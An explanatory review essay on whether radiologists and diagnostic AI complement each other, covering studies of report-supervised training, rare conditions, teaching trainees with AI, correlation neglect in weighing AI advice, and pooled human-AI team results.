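Research on finding tumours in CT scans shows how easily one failed attempt can mislead. Programs that outline tumours usually learn from radiologists' outlines, each of which can take 30 minutes to draw. Hospitals have far more written reports, which give the number, size and position of the tumours. *Report Supervision* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained programs on both outlines and reports. A language model first extracted the facts from each report, and the training then penalized the program whenever the tumours it outlined did not match these facts. At test time the program got only the scan.

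On scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data, this raised the F1 score by up to 15% compared with training on outlines alone. The F1 score combines the share of tumours found with the share of alarms that are correct. The method helped when there were only 50 outlines. It also helped when the researchers added 41,418 scans with reports to a collection with outlines for 3,488 scans of pancreatic tumours, which eight radiologists had taken five years to make, so a program trained only on that collection still had more to learn from scans.

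Other ways of using reports did much worse. One common method first trains a program to match scans with their reports and then trains it to outline tumours. In these experiments, the matching step helped only a little or made the results worse. A hospital that had tried only this method might have concluded that a program could learn nothing more from its reports, or that the remaining tumours were invisible on the scans.

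A larger dataset can also leave out the cases that matter. In another method, one program outlines tumours in new scans, and a second program learns from those outlines. The method discards scans in which the first program missed a tumour mentioned in the scan's report. Bassi and colleagues point out that there is most to learn from those scans.

### The long-tail hypothesis

These experiments compare training methods with one another, so they don't show whether better training closes a gap between an algorithm and a radiologist. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares algorithms with radiologists on chest X-rays. The long tail is the many conditions that are each uncommon but together affect many patients. According to the long-tail hypothesis, people will stay useful in diagnosing them because they can learn from a few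 examples, while algorithms need many.

In the study, 227 radiologists each read 30 to 120 X-rays from a set of 324 and estimated the probability of 79 conditions. The researchers compared them with two algorithms. CheXpert learned from 224,316 X-rays labeled for 12 conditions and can report only those 12. CheXzero learned from more than 377,000 X-rays and their radiology reports. To judge a new X-ray, it compares how well the image matches a sentence saying a condition is present and one saying it is absent, so it can assess any condition that someone can name.

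For many of the conditions no definitive test exists, so the reference standard was the average probability given by a panel of chest specialists. The researchers scored each judge by concordance. For a given condition, let p be the judge's probability for a patient and c the panel's average. For two patients i and j, concordance is

C = Pr( pᵢ > pⱼ, given that cᵢ > cⱼ ),

which is how often the judge puts two patients in the same order as the panel. A tie counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1.

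| | Conditions covered | Concordance on those | Concordance on all 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 | below 0.54 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For the last column, the researchers gave CheXpert a score of 0.5 on each condition it doesn't cover. Its average is then (12 × 0.72 + 67 × 0.5) / 79, or about 0.53.

A comparison of the radiologists with CheXpert alone would have shown a complement profile, with the algorithm better on the 12 conditions it had learned and the radiologists better on the other 67, which made up more than 40% of all positive findings. But CheXpert was weak on those 67 only because it lacked labels for them. CheXzero assessed the same X-rays and was more accurate on average than the radiologists over all 79 conditions. On the 12 that all three could assess, it also did better than the radiologists in each group (rare,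 moderately common and common). CheXzero had more training images than CheXpert and used a different method, so we can't say how much each contributed, but neither gave it any extra facts about the patients.

### How much the ranking proves

Researchers can calculate concordance even for conditions that hardly anybody has. But for 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel gave no patient a probability above 50%. For those conditions, the score measures whether a judge shares the panel's slight suspicions, and gives little evidence of whether the judge would find the disease.

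The treatment of ties may also have held the radiologists back. Take four patients and one condition (an invented example):

| Patient | Panel's average | Radiologist's estimate | Algorithm's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 0.3 |
| B | 10% | 0% | 0.4 |
| C | 4% | 0% | 0.2 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |

There are six pairs of patients. The radiologist puts A above the other three and ties the rest, which gives (3 + 1.5) / 6 = 0.75. The algorithm orders every pair correctly except A and B, and scores 5/6, or 0.83. Yet the radiologist ranks first the one patient who probably has the condition, while the algorithm ranks B above A. A radiologist who writes 0% for nearly everyone, which is natural for a rare condition, will have many more ties than an algorithm that produces fine-grained scores.

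Agarwal and colleagues also measured the distance between a judge's probability and the panel's, and some of their conclusions changed. They consider this measure misleading for rare conditions. If the panel gives almost every patient 1%, a judge who always says 0% without looking at the X-rays is off by only one point for almost every patient. That is a good reason to prefer concordance, but the result still depends on which measure is used.

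CheXzero's scores rank patients but aren't probabilities, and a hospital would also need a cutoff for each condition before it could act on them. Choosing a cutoff is hard when a condition is rare, and the average prevalence in the study was 2.4%, or about eight patients in 324.

Finally, 0.67 and 0.58 are averages over conditions, so the radiologists may still have done better than CheXzero on some of them. CheXzero's concordance varied much more across conditions than the radiologists' did (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.06). If its scores follow a bell curve, it fell below the radiologists' average of 0.58 on roughly a quarter of the conditions, though some of that spread must be chance. The study is good evidence that rarity by itself doesn't give people a lasting advantage, but much weaker evidence that an algorithm could replace people on every rare condition.

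### Newer models on rare and difficult cases

Algorithms have since improved at recognising conditions for which they had no labelled examples. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams trained programs on about 143,000 chest X-rays. The organisers tested the programs on 30 conditions that were labelled in the training data and six rarer ones that were not, including goitre and scoliosis. The winning program ranked a patient with the condition above one without it about 93% of the time for the 30 labelled conditions and about 81% for the six unlabelled ones.

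The winner's decisions on the six were still poor. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, its F1 score was 0.12, while three teams whose rankings were no better than chance scored 0.23, which a program can achieve by flagging patients indiscriminately. At least part of the problem was the cutoff, which is much easier to fix than an inability to recognise the condition. Dong and colleagues had no radiologists take the same test, so their results can't show whether radiologists or the programs are better.

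RADAR, a model that reads abdominal CT scans, allows a direct comparison with radiologists. Its developers, at Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Hangzhou, trained it on more than 400,000 scans and the accompanying reports, without labelling anything by hand, according to their summary, *RADAR*. It covers 146 conditions. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists on 300 patients, and three senior radiologists did slightly better than the model. The radiologists worked without the symptoms, history and laboratory results they would normally consult, so the comparison is a fair test of what each had learned about reading scans, but it probably understates how well the radiologists do at work. The radiologists may also still have been ahead on some of the rarest conditions, which an average over all 146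 would not show.

Outside imaging, LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* (2026) describes DeepRare, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University system that can identify rare diseases earlier and more accurately than experienced clinicians.

General-purpose models show most plainly why one failed attempt to close the gap shouldn't be trusted. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases chosen to separate experts from novices. In September 2025, radiologists were right on 83% of the cases, trainees on 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, on 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro, a newer model, on the same cases with the same prompt. It was right on 51% in one version and on 57% in another, averaged over three runs. The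 first version beat the trainees by three cases, which could easily be luck, but the improvement on GPT-5 is too large for that. GPT-5 had mistaken an inflamed appendix for a blockage of the bowel, and the newer model recognised it from the same images. About half of the 53-point gap between the radiologists and GPT-5 therefore came from something GPT-5 had failed to learn.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that by the second edition of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, the most accurate model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But on a score that rewards confident right answers, penalizes confident wrong ones and gives zero for "I don't know", radiologists earned 989 of 2,000 possible points and the best model 758. The researchers found that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined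 to answer more often. This gap may therefore also be a learning failure, since a model needs no extra facts about a patient to learn how often its answers are wrong.

### Teaching the human

The learning test can also be applied to the human. A human who sees all the algorithm's inputs could in principle learn to match it, but it is an open question whether any training a hospital could realistically provide would be enough.

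In *Tool and tutor?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues tested this at a large teaching hospital in China by teaching 336 medical trainees to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, each trainee classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant. Surgery had confirmed the 15 malignant cases, and the 15 benign ones had shown no significant change in three years. The researchers randomly divided the trainees into four groups of 84. One group had help from an AI during the workshop, one while classifying the 30 scans, one during both and one during neither. In the workshop, the AI outlined the suspicious spot and gave a probability of cancer and seven measurements.

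| AI help | All scans right | Malignant scans right | Benign scans right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 79% | 57% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 75% | 67% |
| In use only | 75.5% | 71% | 80% |
| In both | 81.3% | 83% | 79% |

The last column follows from the other two because half of the scans were benign. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans, or 83.3%.

Only the first two rows test learning, because both groups judged the scans without the AI. The workshop with AI raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, or about one more correct judgment in every 30 scans, and closed about a fifth of the gap to the AI. The third group did better still, but its members could see the AI's opinion, so we can't tell from their result what they had learned.

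Trainees from the AI workshop were right more often on benign scans and somewhat less often on malignant ones, although the second difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of their improvement to 71% accuracy seems to be real learning, but some of it may have come from becoming less willing to call a scan malignant. The trainees without AI had called 61% of the scans malignant when only half were, so calling fewer malignant would by itself have raised their accuracy. But if we treat each group as a single reader and assume the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, even the best possible cutoff would have raised it to only about 69%.

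The third group also failed to learn to make full use of its scans and AI opinions. The fourth group, which had attended the AI workshop, was given the same scans and opinions and was right 5.8 percentage points more often. Almost all of the difference came from scans on which the AI was right. The third group rejected the AI's correct answers 22.8% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the fourth group. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong answers.

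A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, gives stronger evidence of learning. One group had the AI's help on the first 15 scans and none on the last 15. On those last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had help. They found more of the cancers, and a larger share of their alarms were correct. A change of cutoff alone would not normally improve both. A third group, which saw the outline and the probability during the workshop but not the other measurements, scored 82.4%.

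The trainees without AI got no comparable feedback as they worked through the scans. The AI's probabilities may have helped mainly because they served as a rough answer key. If so, the trainees might have learned as much or more from the confirmed diagnoses. He and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of feedback. A hospital that wants to know how far its radiologists could improve should probably try giving them confirmed diagnoses first, since the AI's answers include its mistakes.

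Learning from one algorithm can also make people's errors more alike. In the first experiment, the researchers calculated how accurate a majority vote of three trainees would be. After the workshop with AI, the vote was right on 73.3% of scans, compared with the 79.7% expected if their errors were independent. Without AI, the figures were 70.5% and 75.6%, so the shortfall was 6.4 points with AI and 5.1 without. This shortfall reflects errors that trainees shared with one another, but complementarity depends more on whether they come to share the algorithm's errors.

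### When people learn the algorithm's habits

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found signs that people can lose some of their own strengths in this way. They recruited 1,096 members of the public online. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the risk that each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In some groups, participants then received an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

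Participants who never received advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero. Participants who received its advice on every defendant almost stopped predicting zero, even in the estimates they made before seeing the advice. Another group received advice on only about 37% of defendants, those for whom a second program, trained on earlier participants' answers, predicted that the advice would improve the participant's estimate. This group still predicted zero 11.0% of the time.

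People who received selective advice still learned. In 62% of cases, their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with 58% for people who always received advice and 52% for people who never did. The improvement was much weaker when Noti and Chen measured the first estimates against what the defendants went on to do. To a large extent, the participants had learned to predict as the algorithm did.

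It is less clear how much the others lost by no longer estimating zero. Low-risk defendants are easier for anybody to predict, so people could be more accurate on them than on the rest and still be less accurate than the algorithm. The loss also depends on how estimates are scored. With squared error, an estimate of zero beats one of 10% only if fewer than 5% of those defendants break the terms. If the penalty is the distance between the estimate and the outcome, zero is better as long as fewer than half do.

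A hospital that trains its radiologists with an algorithm can check for the same effect by having them read new scans alone before and after the training. It can then compare their results on the findings where they used to outperform the algorithm. If they improve on common findings but get worse on rare ones, the gap between them and the algorithm will shrink on both, but on the rare ones it will shrink because the radiologists have picked up the algorithm's weakness. These experiments were too short to reveal any loss of skill after long use of AI, so the hospital would have to repeat the check over time.

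## Measuring how people use the algorithm's opinion

In the 80/20 example, dividing the scans between the algorithm and the radiologist would make 93% of the answers right. If the hospital instead showed the radiologist the algorithm's opinion on every scan, a radiologist who hadn't learned when to trust it might follow it on a random half of them. Accuracy would then be 86.5%, halfway between the radiologist's 85% and the algorithm's 88%. A hospital that measured only this result would conclude that the two don't complement each other. If the radiologist learned to follow the algorithm on nine in ten common findings and one in ten rare ones, accuracy would rise to 91.7%, although neither would have become better at reading scans.

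A learning failure can hide real complementarity or make it appear where there is none. To find out whether either has happened, researchers have to measure the performance of the human alone, the algorithm alone, and the human with the algorithm's opinion.

### Varying what radiologists see

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how radiologists use an algorithm's predictions, with the 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays that also appear in the long-tail study. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers created four conditions by varying whether the radiologists also saw CheXpert's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the X-ray, so the history was contextual information.

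Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing different radiologists would have needed a very large sample. Each radiologist therefore worked both with and without the AI, in one of three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. The second and third designs show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes with the AI's prediction, though in the third the change could also come from taking a second look.

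Five chest specialists set the reference standard by reading every X-ray together with the patient's history and estimating the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present if their average was above 50%. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI ranked a patient with a finding above a patient without it 85% of the time, more often than 78% of the radiologists did. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' would have raised this to 88%, so the two together could do only slightly better than the AI alone.

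Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly change the radiologists' average error, which was about 0.22, measured as the distance between their probabilities and the standard (0 or 1). Clinical history reduced it by 4%, or about 0.01. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. But the average combined opposite effects. The AI reduced error when it was confident that a finding was absent and increased error when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that the finding was absent less accurate.

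The effect of the history is direct evidence that contextual information is useful, but it is small. It may also be slightly inflated because the specialists saw the same histories, so a radiologist who reads the history may agree with them more often even when the history has misled both the radiologist and the specialists.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs. It uses odds, p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

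log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(own odds).

The AI's factor is the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A person who weighs both opinions correctly has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, they give the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The right factor depends on what the radiologist already knows. If the AI's prediction is based on a shadow that the radiologist has also noticed, it adds little and the factor should be close to 1. Radiologists with correlation neglect use the factor that would be right for someone who had not seen the X-ray.

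The researchers fitted the model to 11,420 pairs of readings with and without the AI. The version with correlation neglect fitted much better than those without it, and gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists therefore seem to have both underweighted the AI and ignored the evidence they shared with it.

An invented case shows how the mistakes combine. A radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction would quadruple the odds for somebody who had not seen the scan. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to about 30%. If the AI's evidence was entirely new, that is too small a change, because the radiologist should have moved to 50%. If the AI only reacted to a shadow the radiologist had already considered, the radiologist should have stayed at 20%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the first situation and do harm in the second.

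Correlation neglect can also move people in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, the AI predicts 30%, and the radiologist, who has seen a suspicious shadow, estimates 60%. Compared with 10%, the AI's 30% looks like evidence for the finding, so the radiologist raises the estimate to about 67%. But if the AI usually gives a much higher probability when such a shadow is real, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. This could explain why AI predictions between 20% and 60% did harm. Radiologists who saw them gave higher probabilities on average than they had without them, while the best use of both opinions would have lowered those probabilities.

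The researchers grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would change the radiologist's belief. They compared the AI's actual effect with the effect it would have if radiologists used it as well as possible.

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the belief moves | Share of readings | Actual change in distance from the standard | Change with best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
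| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by these shares, the actual changes almost cancel out (+0.002), while the best use of the AI would have reduced the distance by 0.077, or about a third. The 0.077 probably overstates how much the AI could have helped, because the calculation of the best use also corrects errors in the radiologists' own probabilities.

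The model comparison covers only complete neglect of the overlap and full allowance for it, so partial neglect might fit better than either. It also assumes that the radiologists' stated probabilities capture all the relevant information that both they and the AI had.

### Which cases should go to the human, the AI or both

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave. For each level of the AI's prediction, they estimated the average loss from wrong decisions when the AI decides alone, when a radiologist decides alone, and when a radiologist decides with the AI's prediction. They inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding, and they priced a radiologist's reading at $10. They assigned each case to the arrangement with the lowest total cost.

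For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that a radiologist should read rises to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. Dividing cases this way would reduce the loss from wrong decisions compared with radiologists working alone. At the point with the lowest loss, it would also save $4.90 of the $10 reading cost.

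If radiologists used the AI's predictions perfectly, the best policy would have them read many more cases with the AI's help. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone. The advice to keep radiologists and the AI apart therefore follows from the mistakes radiologists make in using the predictions, and a hospital that corrected those mistakes would need a new policy.

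The calculation treats one finding at a time, but the policy might give the same X-ray to the AI for one finding and to a radiologist for another, and then the hospital would save little reading time. Radiologists might also change how they read if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI was unsure about.

### When double counting costs more than the AI adds

Amin and colleagues model a person's gain from the AI's advice as the value of the advice minus the loss from misusing it. Both the value and the loss depend on the overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.

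Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate a child's bone age, and guessing the average for children of that age would give a squared error of 1. Each judge has as much evidence as that average provides, so either alone has a squared error of 0.5. The radiologist sees the AI's estimate, treats the two estimates as independent, and takes the mean of the average and both estimates. The formulas of Amin and colleagues then give these results.

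| Overlap | Value of the AI's new information | Cost of double counting | Radiologist's error with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.433 |
| 67% | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.482 |
| 85% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.522 |

As the overlap grows, the AI adds less information and the double counting does more harm. At 85% overlap, the radiologist does worse with the AI than without it. For example, at 100% overlap the two estimates are the same number, and the best answer is halfway between the average for the child's age and that number. A radiologist who counts the number twice moves too far, going two-thirds of the way from the average to it.

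What a hospital should do also depends on how much evidence the AI has. With the numbers above, there are three patterns:

- **Overlap below 50%.** The AI always helps the radiologist, however weak it is. At 45% overlap, it does better alone than the radiologist does with it once it has about 1.5 times the radiologist's evidence.
- **Overlap between 50% and 75%.** A weak AI makes the radiologist worse. At 67% overlap, the pair beats both of its members only if the AI has between 0.68 and 1.10 times the radiologist's evidence.
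- **Overlap above 75%.** The pair is never the best choice. The radiologist should work alone until the AI has more evidence, and then the AI should take over.

A radiologist who allowed for the overlap would avoid all of this. At 85% overlap, learning to allow for it would turn a loss of 0.022 into a gain of 0.020. That gain would still be small, so a hospital with such a pair shouldn't expect much from training.

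*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds distrust to a version of the model for yes-or-no questions. If a person ignores the overlap but gives the AI's evidence a weight β, the AI can make their performance worse only if the overlap is above 1 − β/2. This limit is 50% with full weight and 75% with half weight. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI about 0.26/0.88 = 0.3 of the weight they gave their own opinion, which would put the limit at about 85%. The comparison is rough because the model assumes that both answers are equally common, but it suggests that the AI did not lower the radiologists' average performance because their distrust limited the damage from double counting.

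People who distrust a good AI also lose some of its benefit. At 50% overlap, if the human gives the AI's opinion full weight, the AI alone does better than the pair once its evidence is 1.62 times as strong as the human's. If the human gives it half weight, this happens at 1.41 times. A hospital that persuades its radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could therefore make them better or worse.

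### Eight patterns of right and wrong

A hospital can look for misuse without fitting a model of beliefs. The clinician gives an answer, sees the AI's, and then makes a final decision. Campagner and colleagues split each of the paired audit's four cells by whether the final decision was right, which makes eight patterns.

If the clinician never abandons an answer on which both agree, the number of right answers that the team gains over each judge is

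- over the AI: wrong AI answers that a correct clinician rejected, minus right AI answers that a mistaken clinician rejected;
- over the clinician: right AI answers that a mistaken clinician accepted, minus wrong AI answers that a correct clinician accepted.

The team beats both the clinician alone and the algorithm alone if and only if both differences are positive. Clinicians sometimes abandon an answer that they and the algorithm agreed on. To account for this, we add to both differences the number of cases where the change corrected a shared error, minus the number where it replaced a shared right answer with a wrong one.

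For the 1,548 knee readings, the first line is 202 − 238 = −36. The clinicians also corrected one error they had shared with the AI and changed 11 right answers they had shared with it to wrong ones. The team therefore had 46 fewer right answers than the AI, a loss of 3.0 percentage points.

The table below uses the published counts for all seven clinical data sets. The last two columns cover cases in which only one of the two judges was right.

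| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Possible gain | Actual gain over the better judge | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 9.4 | −5.6 | 37% | 85% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 9.9 | −3.6 | 41% | 86% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 14.4 | −3.0 | 16% | 91% |
| Small-bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 8.9 | −0.5 | 34% | 85% |
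| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 12.0 | +1.6 | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 10.2 | +3.4 | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 16.3 | +9.4 | 81% | 90% |

Every pair had a possible gain of at least 8.9 points, but only three achieved any of it. The spinal team achieved more than half, even though its members changed 16 shared right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 10 shared errors.

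In all four failures the AI was the better judge, and the counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that the teams failed because clinicians who had been wrong seldom accepted its right answers. In the bleeding data, clinicians kept 649 wrong answers that the AI would have corrected, and gave up only 75 right answers because of it. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in the four failures, clinicians who had been right still rejected the AI's wrong answers 85% to 91% of the time.

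The ulcerative colitis and small-bowel data support this reading. In both, clinicians accepted 34% of the AI's useful corrections, but only the colitis team beat its better member. The main difference is that the colitis clinicians were more accurate than their AI. When the AI is more accurate, there are more cases that only the AI gets right, so clinicians who are just as reluctant to change their minds miss more useful corrections. This is enough to produce the pattern even if the AI doesn't affect clinicians' willingness to correct it. Seven data sets, five of them with simulated AIs, can't rule out such an effect, but these clinicians mostly needed to learn when to accept the AI's opinion.

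### Evidence from reviews and exam questions

Much of the other evidence comes from tasks outside medicine. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Its 1,621 participants either judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Of these participants, 283 worked alone, and the rest saw an AI's answer, its confidence and, in some groups, an explanation.

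| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Choosing perfectly | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 38% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 36% |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% | 21% |

The teams beat both people and the AI on all three tasks but achieved only 21% to 38% of the possible gain. There were only 20 logic questions, and Riedl and Weidmann found that the teams' advantage on these might not hold for other questions of the same kind.

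They also found that people with the AI did worse than people alone on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. This would happen to anyone who sometimes follows advice, so comparing how often people followed good and bad advice is more informative. On beer reviews that the AI judged correctly, its advice removed about 58% of the errors that people made alone. On those it judged wrongly, its advice turned about 15% of their right answers into wrong ones. The figures were similar for book reviews, and were 59% and 24% for logic questions. The participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to a considerable extent, though they did this least well on the logic questions, where they were also least accurate alone.

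A conversation with an AI may convey more than a single answer. Kong and colleagues studied people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then consulted one of two older chatbots and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it warranted. Unlike in the X-ray experiment, the data were inconsistent with complete correlation neglect. But the overlap between people's own evidence and the AI's was only about 7% for one chatbot and 13% for the other, so there was little evidence to count twice.

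The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the person's first answer and the AI's, using the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. With the stronger chatbot, GPT-4o, the rule was 2.6 points more accurate than people had been. With the weaker one it was 1.4 points less accurate, probably because people could read the chatbot's reasoning and notice when it was bad. Radiologists can't do this if their hospital shows them only a probability.

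Whether these teams beat GPT-4o depends on how one scores GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues kept only the answers for which the chatbot had recommended a definite option. On those, the chatbot was right 88% of the time and the teams 85%. Riedl and Weidmann, using the same experiment, put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71% and found that the teams did better. By leaving out conversations without a clear recommendation, Kong and colleagues probably removed many of the chatbot's failures, where a person might have been useful. A hospital should decide in advance how to count the cases on which its algorithm gives no clear answer.

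### Whether people learn when to trust the AI

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had seen only fifty examples of the AI's predictions before they began. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether more training or experience would correct the radiologists' mistakes. It might, because in the lung cancer experiment, medical trainees who had already practised with the AI made better use of its opinions.

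People who judge their own accuracy well may also gain more from an algorithm's opinion. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists, using yes-or-no answers on 15 findings. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. A radiologist one standard deviation better calibrated in this sense gained about half a percentage point more, roughly doubling the average gain.

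The finding is fragile, however. It was strongest among the 35 radiologists who always reread the X-ray when they saw the AI's prediction, so some of their gain may have come from rereading. It was no longer statistically significant when Martin compared confidence with accuracy within each of ten bands of confidence. The study also can't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use an AI.

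Reliance does change over a longer period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the rate of agreement would rise in either case. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. The original diagnoses might have been wrong, or treatment might have dissolved the clots. To tell learning from complacency, the hospital would need a reference standard for the disagreements and the radiologists'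 own answers from before they saw the AI's. If the radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the AI's right answers and still reject its wrong ones.

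## What studies of clinicians working with AI have found

A study can show that clinicians and an AI complement each other only if it measures the performance of the clinicians alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same or comparable cases. Many studies don't measure the AI alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, in which radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%. The trial is good evidence that AI support improves screening, but radiologists took part in both groups, so we can't tell what they added to the AI. With equally few false alarms, the two complement each other if the AI alone would have found 75% of the cancers, but the radiologists made its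 results worse if it would have found 85%.

In the Swedish trial, cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but chance could explain the difference. A trial that puts each woman in only one group can compare averages, but to calculate the possible gain or count shared errors, researchers also need both the radiologist's and the AI's opinion on the same mammogram. Jiang and colleagues (2024), cited by Amoei and colleagues, found that the lesions radiologists have trouble diagnosing on screening mammograms are also difficult for AI. We can't tell from this overlap alone whether these tumours are barely visible on the image or the AI learned from radiologists' readings to overlook the same signs.

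*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that studies should compare physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, and should not compare AI alone with physicians, because regulators require human oversight and a physician will make the decision anyway. Those two groups are enough for a hospital that must keep its physicians and only wants to know whether to buy the AI, but not for one that wants to know whether its second reader should be a person.

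Comparing human-AI teams only with unaided humans also makes success easy to show, because a clinician who performs poorly alone but copies a good AI would count as a success. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 reports, found favourable results in 121, but the reports compared teams with human-only practice, and some of the benefits were speed or users' acceptance.

### Reviews of earlier experiments

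Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that allowed a comparison between people working with an AI and the better of the two working alone. On average, the teams did worse. They tended to do better when the people were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better than the people.

The seven clinical data sets showed the same split, which can arise simply because people are slow to change their minds. Suppose that only the better judge is right on 18% of cases and only the worse judge on 8%. The person accepts 40% of the AI's useful corrections and rejects 85% of its wrong answers. If the person is the better judge, the team gains 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points from the AI's corrections and loses 0.15 × 18 = 2.7 to its errors, so it finishes half a point above the person alone. If the AI is the better judge, the person corrects 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 points of its errors but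 rejects 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 points of its right answers. The team then finishes four points below the AI, although the person accepts and rejects its answers at the same rates as before.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the 106 experiments predate today's language models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied widely, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

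A more recent review covers 52 clinical studies. According to *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a summary on the HIFA health-information forum, the AI often helped clinicians, but the teams rarely achieved full complementarity. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. We should expect this if an AI mainly corrects errors, since juniors make more of them. It doesn't mean that juniors complement the AI better.

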